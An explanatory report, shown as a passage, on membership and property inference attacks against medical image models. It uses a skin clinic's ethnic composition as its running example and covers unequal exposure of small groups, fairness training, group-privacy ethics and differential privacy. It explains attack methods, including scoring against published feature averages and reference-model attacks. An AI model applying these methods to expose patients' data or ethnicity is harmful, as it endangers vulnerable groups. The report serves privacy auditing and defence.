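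The same reasoning applies to averages of image features. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test for any published list of averages. For each feature, the attacker subtracts the population average from both the published average and the person's value, then multiplies the two differences. The sum of these products tends to be higher for people in the dataset. Gaucher and colleagues prove that when there are more features than records, small errors in the averages don't prevent the attack, however the publisher introduces them.

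In their simplest case, where the features are independent and the averages exact, members score about √(d ÷ n) standard deviations higher than other people, where d is the number of features and n the number of records. If the clinic published the averages of 768 features over its 2,000 photographs, the difference would be 0.6 standard deviations, or an AUC of about 0.67. Publishing separate averages for the 100 photographs of people from outside the community would raise the difference for that group to 2.8 standard deviations and the AUC to about 0.97. Publishing averages by ethnic group therefore exposes the smallest groups most.

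Real image features would probably leak less about individuals than these figures suggest. Many of them are correlated, so 768 features may contain only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones. Two photographs of the same mole can also have quite different features if the lighting or angle changes, whereas a person's DNA profile is essentially the same in every sample. The attacker would usually need the photograph the clinic used, or a close match. A suitable reference population is also harder to find, because it has to match the clinic's cameras as well as its patients.

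Inferring composition from these averages is easier than detecting any one patient. The attacker needs no photograph of any patient, and a single feature that separates the groups well may be enough. Averaging more photographs makes each patient harder to detect but makes the estimate of the group's share more precise.

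## When being in the dataset reveals ethnicity, and who is most exposed

An attacker who can test whether someone contributed to a set of averages can run a similar test on a trained model. Being in the clinic's data is strong evidence of belonging to the community, but the test is sometimes wrong, so a positive result is weaker evidence.

Suppose the clinic's 2,000 photographs each show a different patient, and the city has 200,000 residents, so 1% of residents are in the data. As before, the community makes up 10% of the city and 95% of the data. The attack flags 50% of the people in the data and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

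| Residents | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Community, in the data | 1,900 | 950 |
| Others, in the data | 100 | 50 |
| Community, not in the data | 18,100 | 181 |
| Others, not in the data | 179,900 | 1,799 |

Of the 2,980 people flagged, 1,131 belong to the community. If the attack flags a neighbour, the chance that she belongs to the community therefore rises from 10% to 38%. It doesn't reach 95%, because about two-thirds of the people flagged aren't in the data. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The probability that a flagged person is in the data is

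(0.01 × 0.50) ÷ (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.336

and the probability that she belongs to the community is 0.336 × 95% + 0.664 × 9.1% = 38%, where 9.1% is the community's share of residents outside the data.

The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate fell to 0.1%, a positive result would raise the probability to 81%. The example also assumes a strong attack. If the scores of people inside and outside the data follow bell curves of equal width, an attack that catches 50% of the people in the data with a 1% false alarm rate has an AUC of 0.95. An attack with an AUC of 0.60 would catch only 2.5% at the same false alarm rate, and a positive result would raise the probability from 10% to 11%.

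The calculations so far assume that the attack has the same error rates for both groups, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose it detects 90% of the 100 patients from outside the community, who are rare in the data, and 48% of the other 1,900. The chance that a neighbour with a positive result belongs to the community barely changes, from 38% to 37%. Unequal false alarm rates matter more. The classifier was trained mostly on the community's skin, so it may make smaller errors on any photograph from the community, and a simple attack treats small errors as a sign of membership. If the attack instead wrongly flags 5% of community members outside the data and 1% of other people, the chance that the neighbour belongs to the community rises from 38% to 50%, but the chance that she is in the data falls from 34% to 27%. A positive result then partly reflects ethnicity rather than membership, as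 it does in the DNA test with a poorly matched reference population.

### Measuring the risk for each patient

Better attacks correct for how easy a photograph is to classify by comparing the target model's confidence with that of reference models, some trained on the photograph and some not. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used this idea to measure the risk to individual patients rather than the average risk across a dataset.

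They used seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, retinal images, mammograms, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that about 100 models had seen any given record and 100 had not. They then calculated an AUC for that record:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) ÷ √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

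Here μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence scores from models trained on the record, μ_out and σ_out are the same for models that weren't, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means are 3.0 and 1.0 and the standard deviations are 0.8 and 0.6, the AUC is Φ(2), or 0.98, so an attacker could almost always tell whether a model had been trained on that record.

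In every dataset, the attack was highly effective against a small subset of patients, even though its average success was close to guessing. A developer who reported only the average would have concluded that the models were safe. The researchers kept the version of each model that performed best on new patients, so the models were not badly overfitted.

Each patient's score was the highest score among their records, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient is in the data. This makes patients with many records look more exposed than they are. An attacker who tests ten records has ten chances of a false alarm, so a 1% false alarm rate per record could become almost 10% per patient. Askari and Golnari, who applied the same method to chest X-ray models, found that the number of records explained 19% to 33% of the variation in patients' scores. When they used the average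 record or a random one instead, the number of records explained at most 4% for all but one type of model. However, taking the maximum can't explain the highest scores, because 99% of patients scored below about 0.61 when Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random.

Larger models exposed more people. On the skin photographs in Fitzpatrick17k, Knolle and colleagues found no images with an AUC of 0.95 or more for a small network with about 1.5 million parameters. The share rose to 1 in 10,000 for a larger version of that network, 1 in 1,000 for a vision transformer (a newer type of network), and 1 in 10 for the same transformer when the images were 128 pixels across instead of 64. The last increase presumably came from finer detail rather than a larger model. Diagnostic accuracy also improved greatly over this range. On chest X-rays, the transformers exposed more patients than the other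 networks but were less accurate.

The length of training can matter as much as the size of the model. Askari and Golnari trained a small network on features from RAD-DINO, the radiology model. After 5 passes through the data, 2.9% of patients had scores of at least 0.9. After 30 passes, 59.3% did, but the network was no better at diagnosing new patients. So some of the exposure is avoidable, even if Knolle and colleagues are right that some trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable.

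They also attacked two public chest X-ray models using a third public model as the only reference. The attack required no training or graphics processor, and its AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. The people in each model's training data came from different hospitals than the people outside it, so the attack may partly have detected the hospital. In a real attack, the two groups would often differ in similar ways.

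### What the attacker needs to know

All these attacks start from a record the attacker already has. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that membership inference would be far more concerning if it worked with much less information about the person. Knolle and colleagues found that it does for some patients. When they blanked out most of each emergency department record, leaving only basic facts such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs, the attack became less successful overall, but some patients still had high scores. The same was true when the attacker had only one of the 12 signals in an ECG.

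They didn't repeat this test with partial images, but an attacker may not need the exact picture used in training. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records also changes a model's predictions for that patient's future records, even when the patient's health has changed. If this holds for skin images, a new photograph of the neighbour's arm might reveal that an older one was in the clinic's data. The paper focuses mainly on a different harm, which requires no attacker. A model that recognizes a patient rather than a disease may misdiagnose that patient later.

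The attacker must also know which group of people the dataset covers. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a published model that predicts how well cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Anyone in its training data therefore has cancer.

### Which groups are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues compared the makeup of the most exposed 1% of records in each dataset with that of the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, records from Black patients were 31% more common in this top 1% than their share of the dataset would predict, so a Black patient's record had about a 1.3% chance of being in it. Records from patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, had a 2.3% chance.

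The figure for Black patients concerns extreme risk, so it doesn't mean a typical Black patient was 31% more exposed than other patients. It also comes from looking at one characteristic at a time, so some of the difference by race may reflect differences in insurance or illness.

The evidence on race is less clear for medical images. Knolle and colleagues think breast density probably confounds the racial comparison in the mammography data. Images of extremely dense breasts were 755% more common than expected in the top 1%, so a racial group with more such images would look more exposed even if race itself made no difference. For chest X-rays, the researchers are concerned that differences between racial groups could go unnoticed, because experts can't readily tell these groups apart in the images. Across the two chest X-ray datasets, the mammograms and the emergency records, 13 of 17 comparisons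 by characteristics such as race, sex, insurance and imaging method found a significant difference, and the four that didn't were one from each dataset.

A group's share of the dataset was a more general predictor, although the correlation was only weak to moderate. Most of the groups that were most overrepresented in the top 1% contributed less than 20% of the records. At the clinic, this would make the 100 patients from outside the community more exposed than the 1,900 from within it, even if the community is a minority in the city. But an attacker who identified one of those 100 patients and inferred her ethnicity from the clinic's composition would get it wrong.

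Unusual medical findings had much larger effects than race did in the emergency records. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were 1,179% more common than expected in the top 1%, although the models were trained to predict breast density and never received the tumour findings. In chest X-rays, Askari and Golnari likewise found that patients with many findings, rare findings or images unlike anyone else's tended to be more exposed. These features still left most of the variation between patients unexplained.

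Removing race from a model's features therefore may not protect patients from membership inference. When Askari and Golnari erased race, sex and age from RAD-DINO's features with LEACE, the AUC of the attack on their most exposed models was 0.907 before and 0.913 afterwards. Some demographic information survived the erasure, but the attack didn't depend on the part they removed.

### Why models memorize rare records

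Adding one person to the data changes a model more when few others in the data resemble that person. Suppose a classifier's predicted chance that a mole is cancerous is the share of similar moles in its training data that are cancerous. If 50 of 100 moles of a common kind are cancerous, adding another cancerous one raises the prediction from 50% to 50.5%. If the data contain only one mole of a rare kind, and it is harmless, adding a cancerous one raises the prediction from 0% to 50%. An attacker could easily detect the second change but not the first.

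Real classifiers are more complicated but have the same problem. They can learn a common kind of mole from a pattern that many photographs share, but they may have to memorize individual examples of a rare kind. According to theoretical work that Knolle and colleagues cite, a model needs to fit such examples to reach the best possible accuracy when the data contain many rare cases. Memorization is then part of how the model learns about rare diseases or small groups.

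In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who knows which group a person belongs to and observes one quantity, such as the model's loss. They show that the attacker's greatest possible advantage for that group is the total variation distance between that quantity's distributions inside and outside the training data. For example, if 70% of a group's training photographs and 50% of its other photographs have a low loss, and the attacker sees only whether the loss is low, the greatest advantage is 20 percentage points.

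A model can reveal which photographs it was trained on even if it doesn't overfit on average. Suppose the loss is 0.3 on every training photograph from a group. On the group's other photographs, it is 0.1 nine times out of ten and 2.1 the rest of the time. Both sets average 0.3, but an attacker could separate them perfectly because only the training photographs have a loss of exactly 0.3. To prevent this, the whole distribution of losses must be the same for new people as for those in the training data, which is especially hard to achieve for a group with few examples.

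In experiments with artificial data, Kulynych and colleagues held one group at 2,500 people and varied the other from 100 to 2,500. The smaller the second group, the more exposed it was compared with the first. Small differences remained in neural networks even when the groups were the same size, perhaps because one group was harder to learn.

They also compared racial groups in two real tabular datasets. For a small neural network trained on census records, the attacker's overall advantage was only 0.4 percentage points, but it differed significantly between racial groups. For a larger network trained on Texas hospital records, the overall advantage was 6.6 points, and almost every pair of racial groups differed. Logistic regression, a simpler model, showed no significant difference between groups in either dataset.

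Larger differences appear in images. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, studied small groups that don't fit a misleading pattern in the data. In one dataset, waterbirds usually appear against water, so a model learns to rely on the background and performs badly on waterbirds shown on land. With a false alarm rate of about 3%, the attack correctly identified 31% of the training images in the most exposed group and 3% in the least exposed, which is no better than guessing. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified 4.6% of training images in the most exposed group and 0.3% in the least exposed.

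The researchers found no such gap in satellite images sorted into 62 categories. When they merged the categories down to four, most groups became less exposed, but one small group remained as exposed as before, so the gap widened. They suggest that models learn simpler features for simpler tasks but keep relying on the misleading pattern. If so, a classifier that only separates cancerous from harmless moles could have a large gap. The most exposed patients might be those with an unusual combination of ethnicity and diagnosis, rather than everyone in one ethnic group.

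### Whether fair training raises the risk

Developers sometimes respond to poor accuracy for one group by training a model to meet a fairness criterion. Researchers disagree about what this does to privacy.

Chang and Shokri (2020) found in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* that fair training can expose the people it is meant to help. They ran membership inference attacks on models before and after training them to satisfy equalized odds on the training data. In an artificial dataset, fair training raised accuracy for the worst-served subgroup from 50% to 79% on the training data but only from 39% to 50% on new data, because the model met the criterion largely by memorizing that subgroup's examples. The attack's accuracy on one person's record rose from 63% to 93%.

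Their most striking result with real data used law school records and decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no tests. The table shows the attack's accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Subgroup | Share of data | Ordinary model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller racial group, negative label | 2.3% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Larger racial group, negative label | 2.7% | 71.1% | 81.8% |
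| Smaller racial group, positive label | 13.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Larger racial group, positive label | 81.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% |

The largest increase was for a small subgroup of the racial majority. The ordinary model had been wrong about most of this subgroup, even in the training data, and fair training forced the model to fit them better. The study is therefore evidence that fair training exposes small subgroups that an ordinary model fits poorly, which need not belong to a racial minority.

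The effect was smaller in neural networks, where the attack's accuracy in the same subgroup rose from 58.9% to 62.8%. On bank marketing data the accuracy hardly changed, but the fair network there predicted the same outcome for nearly everyone, so it had learned little that could leak.

The method Chang and Shokri used can also exaggerate the risk to small groups, because it chooses the best threshold for each group after seeing who was in the data. With only one person in the data and one outside it, some threshold will separate them perfectly half the time by chance. Kulynych and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a model that had learned nothing from its data, and the attack still appeared to have a 4-point advantage for a group of 50. They think the error should largely cancel out when comparing a fair model with an ordinary one, so the conclusion about fair training probably stands.

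Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, found the opposite in neural networks trained to detect smiles in CelebA. Training on blends of male and female examples reduced gender bias and lowered the accuracy of membership inference from 59.8% to 53.2%, because the fair model was less confident about most of its training photographs. An extended version, *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025), confirmed the fall with a stronger attack that uses reference models. Fair training also made it harder to infer a person's gender from the model's output (accuracy fell from 56.5% to 47.5%), but barely harder to infer it from the model's internal features (83.4% to 82.9%).

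However, Tian and colleagues found that an attacker who can query both the original model and the fair one can do much better. Suppose the fair model gives two photographs the same confidence, 0.75, but the original model gave them 0.90 and 0.76. The large drop for the first suggests that it was in the training data, since fair training tends to change confidence more for training photographs than for others. An attacker could get both sets of answers by recording an online model's outputs before and after an update, and could prompt the update by reporting a bias.

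The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Chang and Shokri report results for each subgroup, while Tian and colleagues emphasize the average, which can hide a rise in risk for a small group. If the attack's accuracy fell from 60% to 53% for 90% of people and rose from 60% to 70% for the other 10%, the average would still fall to 54.7%. The studies also used different training methods. Forcing a model to make equal errors on its training data encourages it to memorize hard cases, whereas blending examples may discourage memorization.

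Zhang and colleagues measured each group separately and found almost no change. One of their methods trains the model to minimize the loss of whichever group it serves worst, and another retrains only the last layer on balanced data. Both improved accuracy for the worst-served group in CelebA, but the attack still identified 4.6% of its training images with the first method and 4.8% with the second, compared with 4.6% for ordinary training. The models had learned largely the same features and memorized largely the same examples.

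Kulynych and colleagues prove that a fairness criterion can limit differences in exposure between groups, but only if it holds for people outside the training data and the attacker uses the same quantity that the criterion equalizes. Statistical parity equalizes a model's predictions, so it may not protect against an attacker who uses the loss. In the Texas hospital data, imposing statistical parity on logistic regression created significant differences in exposure between racial groups, while the ordinary model had shown none. A clinic that retrains its classifier to be fairer would need to test each group's exposure again, including against an attacker who saved the old model's answers.

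## Whether revealing a group's presence is a harm

If an attacker learns that a particular patient's photograph was in the clinic's data, that patient has reason to object. It is less obvious who is worse off when the competitor learns only that 95% of the patients belong to one community. Researchers disagree about this, partly because some are thinking about individual patients and others about the clinic or the community.

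### Facts about a population

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, tells a parable about a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and her insurance premiums rise. They would have risen even if she had never been in the study, so the harm came from the finding rather than from her participation. The finding may also help her by persuading her to quit. Following this reasoning, differential privacy, which Dwork helped to invent, limits how much including Mary's record in the data can affect her, but doesn't protect her from the study's conclusions.

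*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) counts an unwanted inference about a person as a privacy breach only if including that person's data caused it. By this test, learning the composition of the clinic's data breaches no patient's privacy. If one member of the community had kept her photograph out, the community's share of the data would have fallen by about 0.0025 percentage points, which no attack could detect.

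Ten researchers, including Dwork, later applied the argument to ethnicity. While the US Census Bureau was preparing to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy, Kenny and colleagues used a trial version of the protected data to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, partly from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate as those based on the 2010 census, which Kenny and colleagues took as a sign that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy.

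Such predictions rely on Bayes' rule. Suppose 40% of the people on a woman's block belong to the community, and 6% of members and 1% of other people have her surname. The probability that she is a member is

(0.40 × 0.06) ÷ (0.40 × 0.06 + 0.60 × 0.01) = 80%

If she moves to a block where 5% of people are members of the group, the probability that she is one falls to 24%, although her ethnicity hasn't changed. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, argue that a prediction like this describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, not the woman. They say that calling it a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

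The same reasoning underlies Domingo-Ferrer's view that property inference poses little risk to individuals. Revealing that an image generator was trained mainly on pictures of white men might embarrass the developer without exposing any of the men. Domingo-Ferrer also warns against unnecessary protection, because meaningful differential privacy can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

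The clinic's 95% doesn't generalize as the smoking finding does. Another sample of smokers would also have shown that smoking causes cancer, and *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) defends only inferences that generalize in this way. The community makes up 70% of the district and 10% of the city, so the clinic's figure mostly shows who goes there, and keeping it secret would do little harm to science. The leak still doesn't breach any one patient's privacy, but the need for scientific knowledge doesn't justify the leak.

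The test also considers only one person's withdrawal at a time. If all 1,900 members of the community had withheld their photographs, the attacker would have found a share of zero. A secret that a whole community shares can therefore get out even though no single member's data changed the result. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) acknowledges that differential privacy doesn't promise to hide secrets contained in many people's data. Its example is a genome, which reveals information about a person's relatives.

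### Facts about the training data

Melis and colleagues accept that any useful model reveals something about the population its data came from. They argue that a leak violates privacy only if the attacker learns more about the training examples than about other members of the same class, which here means other photographs with the same label.

Suppose an attacker learns from the lesion classifier that cancerous moles tend to have irregular borders. This is true of cancerous moles everywhere, and a classifier that didn't reflect it would be less useful. By contrast, the 95% figure describes only the clinic's photographs. Melis and colleagues see no legitimate reason for a model to leak properties unrelated to its task, and call such leaks an artifact of the learning process.

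This position can be reconciled with Dwork's because they address different questions. Dwork asks what changes if one person withdraws, while Melis and colleagues ask what an attacker can learn about a participant in federated learning. The clinic's participation makes a detectable difference, since it raises the community's share of the combined photographs from 5% to 14%. The two positions are closest when the participant is a phone that holds one family's photographs, the kind of case that Domingo-Ferrer treats as an exception.

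However, a leak in this sense need not hurt anyone. One of Melis and colleagues' examples is inferring whether the people in someone's photographs wear glasses, which few people would mind. The standard is also hard to apply when group membership is related to the task. Hartmann and colleagues showed that the correct prediction for an ambiguous case can depend on the mix of patients, so an accurate model may have to reflect part of that mix. Suri and Evans also concede that property inference is hard to distinguish from the purpose of statistical learning.

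### The interests of a group

Someone who wants to harm a community may not need to identify any of its members. A hostile official who knew the ethnic composition of every clinic in the city could decide which ones to close. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) observes that data analysis often aims at groups and that the individual is often incidental. The resulting decisions can put whole groups at risk, even if nobody is named. The book asks whether a group can therefore have a privacy interest of its own, beyond the interests of each member.

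One objection to a group right against inferences is that many groups in data analysis exist only in the analysis. People who drive red cars and shop late at night don't know that they form a group, so it is hard to see how they could hold or exercise a right together. An ethnic community with its own associations and leaders could much more plausibly do so. But even for such a community, an absolute right would go too far, because today's members could use it to block medical research that future members will need.

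*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) focuses on how people use predictions. It holds that a prediction of sensitive information violates the privacy of a person or group if it draws on many other people's data, the person or group doesn't know about it or doesn't want it, and it leads to decisions that affect someone's well-being or freedom. The prediction doesn't have to be correct. In the membership attack described earlier, 1,849 of the 2,980 people flagged didn't belong to the community. If an official treated all 2,980 as members, those 1,849 would also be victims.

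Mühlhoff calls the step from a probability to a decision about one person the "prediction gap". The neighbour who had a 38% chance of belonging to the community either gets a visit from the official or doesn't. On this view, people who supply data have duties to others, because their data allow predictions about third parties. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) notes the same effect on people who never contributed data, but doubts that anyone can prevent it if the model relies on statistical facts about the population.

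The dispute between Mühlhoff and the differential privacy researchers is partly about words. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* agrees that statistical inferences can cause harm, but denies that the harm is a failure of confidentiality. The choice of words still affects who has to act. The official is responsible if the harm is discrimination, and whoever released the model is also responsible if it is a privacy violation as well. Mühlhoff's position is demanding because it treats decisions based on predictions as generally wrong, even when the predictions are reasonable, and medicine depends on such decisions. Mühlhoff does accept that the interest has to be weighed against beneficial uses.

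### Indigenous data governance

Indigenous peoples have gone furthest in putting the idea of group authority over data into practice. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Alliance objects that such principles promote sharing while ignoring history and differences in power.

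Under CARE, the main question about a dataset of Indigenous patients' photographs is whether the people concerned have authority over it and benefit from it. A developer who never asked them could fail this standard even if the model leaked nothing. Publishing the dataset's ethnic composition could meet the standard if the community agreed to it and expected better care as a result.

The alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes CARE as a minimum standard and gives priority to a community's own rules where they exist. An example is OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), a set of First Nations principles from Canada that predates CARE and helped shape it. The statement also applies CARE to data researchers have already collected, which would include old image collections.

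The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* describes the approach as relevant to research with marginalized groups in general. Extending it beyond Indigenous peoples requires deciding who speaks for each group. A First Nation may have a government that can negotiate with a hospital, but an immigrant community spread across a city may have several rival associations or none. CARE is also based on Indigenous peoples' rights to govern themselves, which other ethnic groups may not have.

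### A hospital, a persecuted minority and a company

*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) suggests that a hospital sharing treatment data might want to conceal its patients' demographics to prevent unfounded claims. A newspaper that learned the clinic's 95% figure might blame the community for skin disease, even though the clinic's location could explain the figure without members being any less healthy than other people.

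In most cities the harm would probably be small, since anyone can see who uses the waiting room. But an attacker who knows the data's ethnic composition can also draw conclusions about the neighbour's ethnicity from her presence in it, as described earlier. This harm depends on her participation, so it counts even under Dwork's test.

The harm can be much greater for a persecuted minority. Suppose an association of exiles trains a model to sort its members' photographs and puts it online without saying who the members are. Their former government infers that the model learned mostly from the minority's faces, and starts watching the association's office. The government could have inferred this without any one member's photograph, but the inference endangers every member. By Dwork's test, which is correct here, no individual member's privacy was breached, but anyone who treated the test as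 a complete account of harm would miss this danger.

If a surveillance company had collected the faces instead, a journalist could use the same inference to expose the persecution. Whether the attack does harm therefore depends on who holds the data and who makes the inference.

Governments have used ethnic labels on faces against minorities. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that Chinese police were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by their appearance. In the city of Sanmenxia, a system checked 500,000 times in one month whether residents were Uyghurs. In December 2020, the Washington Post and IPVM, a research firm that covers video surveillance, described a Huawei document about a 2018 test of software that could raise an alarm when a camera detected a Uyghur face. Huawei said it was only a test.

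These systems classify new images of people in front of a camera, and they are not known to infer anything about training data. They show that some authorities want to identify people by ethnicity, and that an authority with enough cameras can do so without attacking a model. Property inference would be more useful to an authority that can't see the people concerned, as in the example of the exiles. The property inference attacks in earlier sections were all research experiments, but a real attack might go unnoticed, because an attacker who sends only ordinary queries leaves little evidence.

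If a company hides how few dark-skinned faces it used to train a model, inferring this can help dark-skinned people. In *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) adapted membership and property inference into a tool for auditors who can only query a model. The tool detected the underrepresentation of a demographic group in training data with AUCs of 0.80 to 1.00. They intend it for researchers and investigative journalists, who can use it without the company's cooperation.

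An auditor could also measure the model's accuracy on dark-skinned and light-skinned faces, but that wouldn't be enough to explain a gap. The gap might come from too few training pictures, bad labels or poorly lit test photographs, and the company would need a different remedy for each. At the lower end of the reported range, an audit that infers whether the training data was balanced is too weak to support an accusation by itself. With an AUC of 0.80, it would give a balanced model a more suspicious score than an unbalanced one in about one in five comparisons.

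The company might reply that its data are a trade secret, which *Attribute Privacy* (2020) gives as a reason to protect a dataset's overall properties even when differential privacy already protects each record. But the secret belongs to the company, not to the people in the pictures, and people whom the model serves badly have an interest in its disclosure. The embarrassment that Domingo-Ferrer mentions can make a company fix its model. Membership inference can also serve accountability, since it can help show, as Melis and colleagues point out, that someone trained a model on health records without permission.

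### How a leak can be unfair

*Discrimination* happens when someone uses the inference against the group. An insurer that learned the clinic's composition might raise prices for all its patients, including the 100 who don't belong to the community. An insurer that wrongly estimated the community's share at 95% would do the same damage.

*Unequal exposure* means that attacks work better on some groups than on others. This is unfair even if no one misuses the results, because some patients take on more risk than others for the same medical benefit. Knolle and colleagues' findings on small groups suggest that the most exposed people are not necessarily the ones an attacker wants to target.

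Fear of a leak can lead to *withdrawal*, where people or institutions stop contributing data. If the clinic left the federation, the number of photographs of community members would fall from 2,800 to 900. By the square-root rule used earlier, this would raise the random error in the model's predictions for members by about 76%. The remaining members might also become easier to detect, because small groups tend to be more exposed, and this could give them a reason to leave too.

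The evidence for withdrawal is weaker than the evidence for unequal exposure, which researchers have measured directly. Bun and colleagues warn that a privacy failure in the census would affect all future government surveys, but they did not measure this effect. The Swedish heart failure project mentioned earlier shows that privacy concerns can stop hospitals from training a model together, though those concerns weren't about ethnicity. A clinic's patients may also never learn that a model leaked their group's share. They would then have no reason to withdraw, but could still suffer discrimination.

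## Protections and what each one stops

Instead of leaving the federation, the clinic could look for a protection that hides its patients' ethnicity and has tolerable drawbacks. The obvious candidate is differential privacy. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) call it the gold standard for protecting patients. Developers usually apply it during training. The computer calculates a separate gradient for each photograph, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise before it updates the weights.

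### Why hiding each photograph doesn't hide the group

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 photographs, no photograph's gradient is longer than 1, and the noise added to the summed gradient for each weight has a standard deviation of 1. One photograph can then shift the average gradient for a weight by at most 0.001, which is also the typical size of the noise in that average, so the noise hides the photograph's effect. But in the earlier example, a batch of community members shifted the average gradient for one weight by 0.25. Even if shortening the gradients reduced that shift to 0.025, it would still be 25 times the size of the noise.

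The formal guarantee weakens for the same reason. *Attribute Privacy* notes that the guarantee for a group of records is meaningful only if the group is small compared with the dataset. Raising a community's share from 20% to 50% in a dataset of 10,000 records requires replacing 3,000 of them. If the guarantee covers replacing one record and δ is zero, one replacement can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, and 3,000 replacements can change it by a factor of at most e^(3000ε). With ε = 0.1, the second limit is e^300, a number with 131 digits. If the guarantee covers only adding or removing a record, each replacement counts as two changes and the second limit becomes e^(6000ε).

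Limiting the factor for 3,000 replacements to 2 would require an ε of about 0.0002. With that much noise, a published count of the community's records in a dataset of 10,000 would typically be wrong by more than 4,000.

The leak seems to survive in practice, although a weak guarantee alone doesn't prove that an attack will succeed. Naidu trained income classifiers only on men's census records and measured the difference in their accuracy between men and women, which is the signal the loss test uses. The difference was 14.3 percentage points without differential privacy and 13.2 points with it, even at ε = 1.

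### Protecting everything a participant holds

In federated learning, the server can apply the same steps to each clinic's whole update rather than to each photograph. The noise must then be large enough to hide everything one clinic contributes, including the fact that 95% of its photographs show community members. With a small ε, an attacker who sees only the shared model can barely tell whether the clinic took part.

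This works much better for phones than for clinics. Suppose ε is 0.1 per participant and δ is zero. Removing all ten clinics would change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^1, or 2.7. The clinics would therefore have been at least 37% as likely to get the same model without any photographs, so it can't have learned much about cancer. With 10,000 phones, the same calculation gives a factor of e^1000, which hardly limits what the model can learn from all of them together.

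With few participants, the noise can be much larger than the updates. Suppose the server shortens each update to a length of at most 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the sum for each weight. In a network with a million weights, the noise has a total length of about 1,000. Averaging over 10,000 phones reduces this to 0.1, but averaging over ten clinics reduces it only to 100, at least 100 times the length of any clinic's update. This helps explain why Melis and colleagues' gender classifier didn't learn with up to 30 participants.

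The clinics also have to trust the server, which sees their updates before it adds the noise. They could avoid this by adding the noise themselves and using secure aggregation.

### What the noise costs different groups

Differential privacy can lower a model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. The clinic has 1,900 photographs of community members and 100 of other people. Training adds the same amount of noise to every weight, but the signal for a feature that helps only the smaller group can be up to 19 times weaker, so the noise hides it more easily. A model also tends to make larger errors on people it has rarely seen, so their photographs produce longer gradients, which training shortens the most.

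*DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) cites a 2019 finding by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov that training with differential privacy reduced accuracy disproportionately for minority groups. Tests on medical images have since given less worrying results. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained networks to detect several conditions, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, in 193,311 chest X-rays from a German hospital. The table shows the average AUC by patient age.

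| Age | Share of training images | No differential privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 3% | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 30 to 59 | 28% | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| 60 to 69 | 24% | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| 70 to 79 | 32% | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| 80 and over | 14% | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

The youngest patients were by far the smallest group, but they lost the least. Women contributed only a third of the images and lost slightly less than men. The researchers think young patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients hold still and have fewer other illnesses. How hard the images are to read may therefore matter more than group size. The model also lost more on diagnoses that were already hard, but with only eight diagnoses, this could easily be chance.

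Two conditions made these results possible. First, the network had already learned from 210,652 public X-rays, so it needed less information from the private ones. Second, the guarantee covers a single image rather than all of a patient's images. The average patient had about four images, so ε for a typical patient is roughly four times the figure in the table.

The results were worse for a small dataset without this head start. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained a network to detect pancreatic cancer from 975 CT scans. At ε = 0.29, accuracy in one age group was 9.5 percentage points lower than for everyone else, and in another it was 9.0 points higher. Without differential privacy, no age group differed by more than 2 points. Each age group had only about 80 test patients, so some of the difference is probably due to chance. At ε = 8, the differences were under 3 points. The clinic's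 2,000 photographs are more like this dataset than like the X-rays.

Neither test compared ethnic groups. In Naidu's newer test on census records, differential privacy hardly changed the gap in error rates between men and women. But the model was trained without any women's records, and the gap was already 78 points without differential privacy, so it had little room to grow.

### Noise designed to hide a group's share

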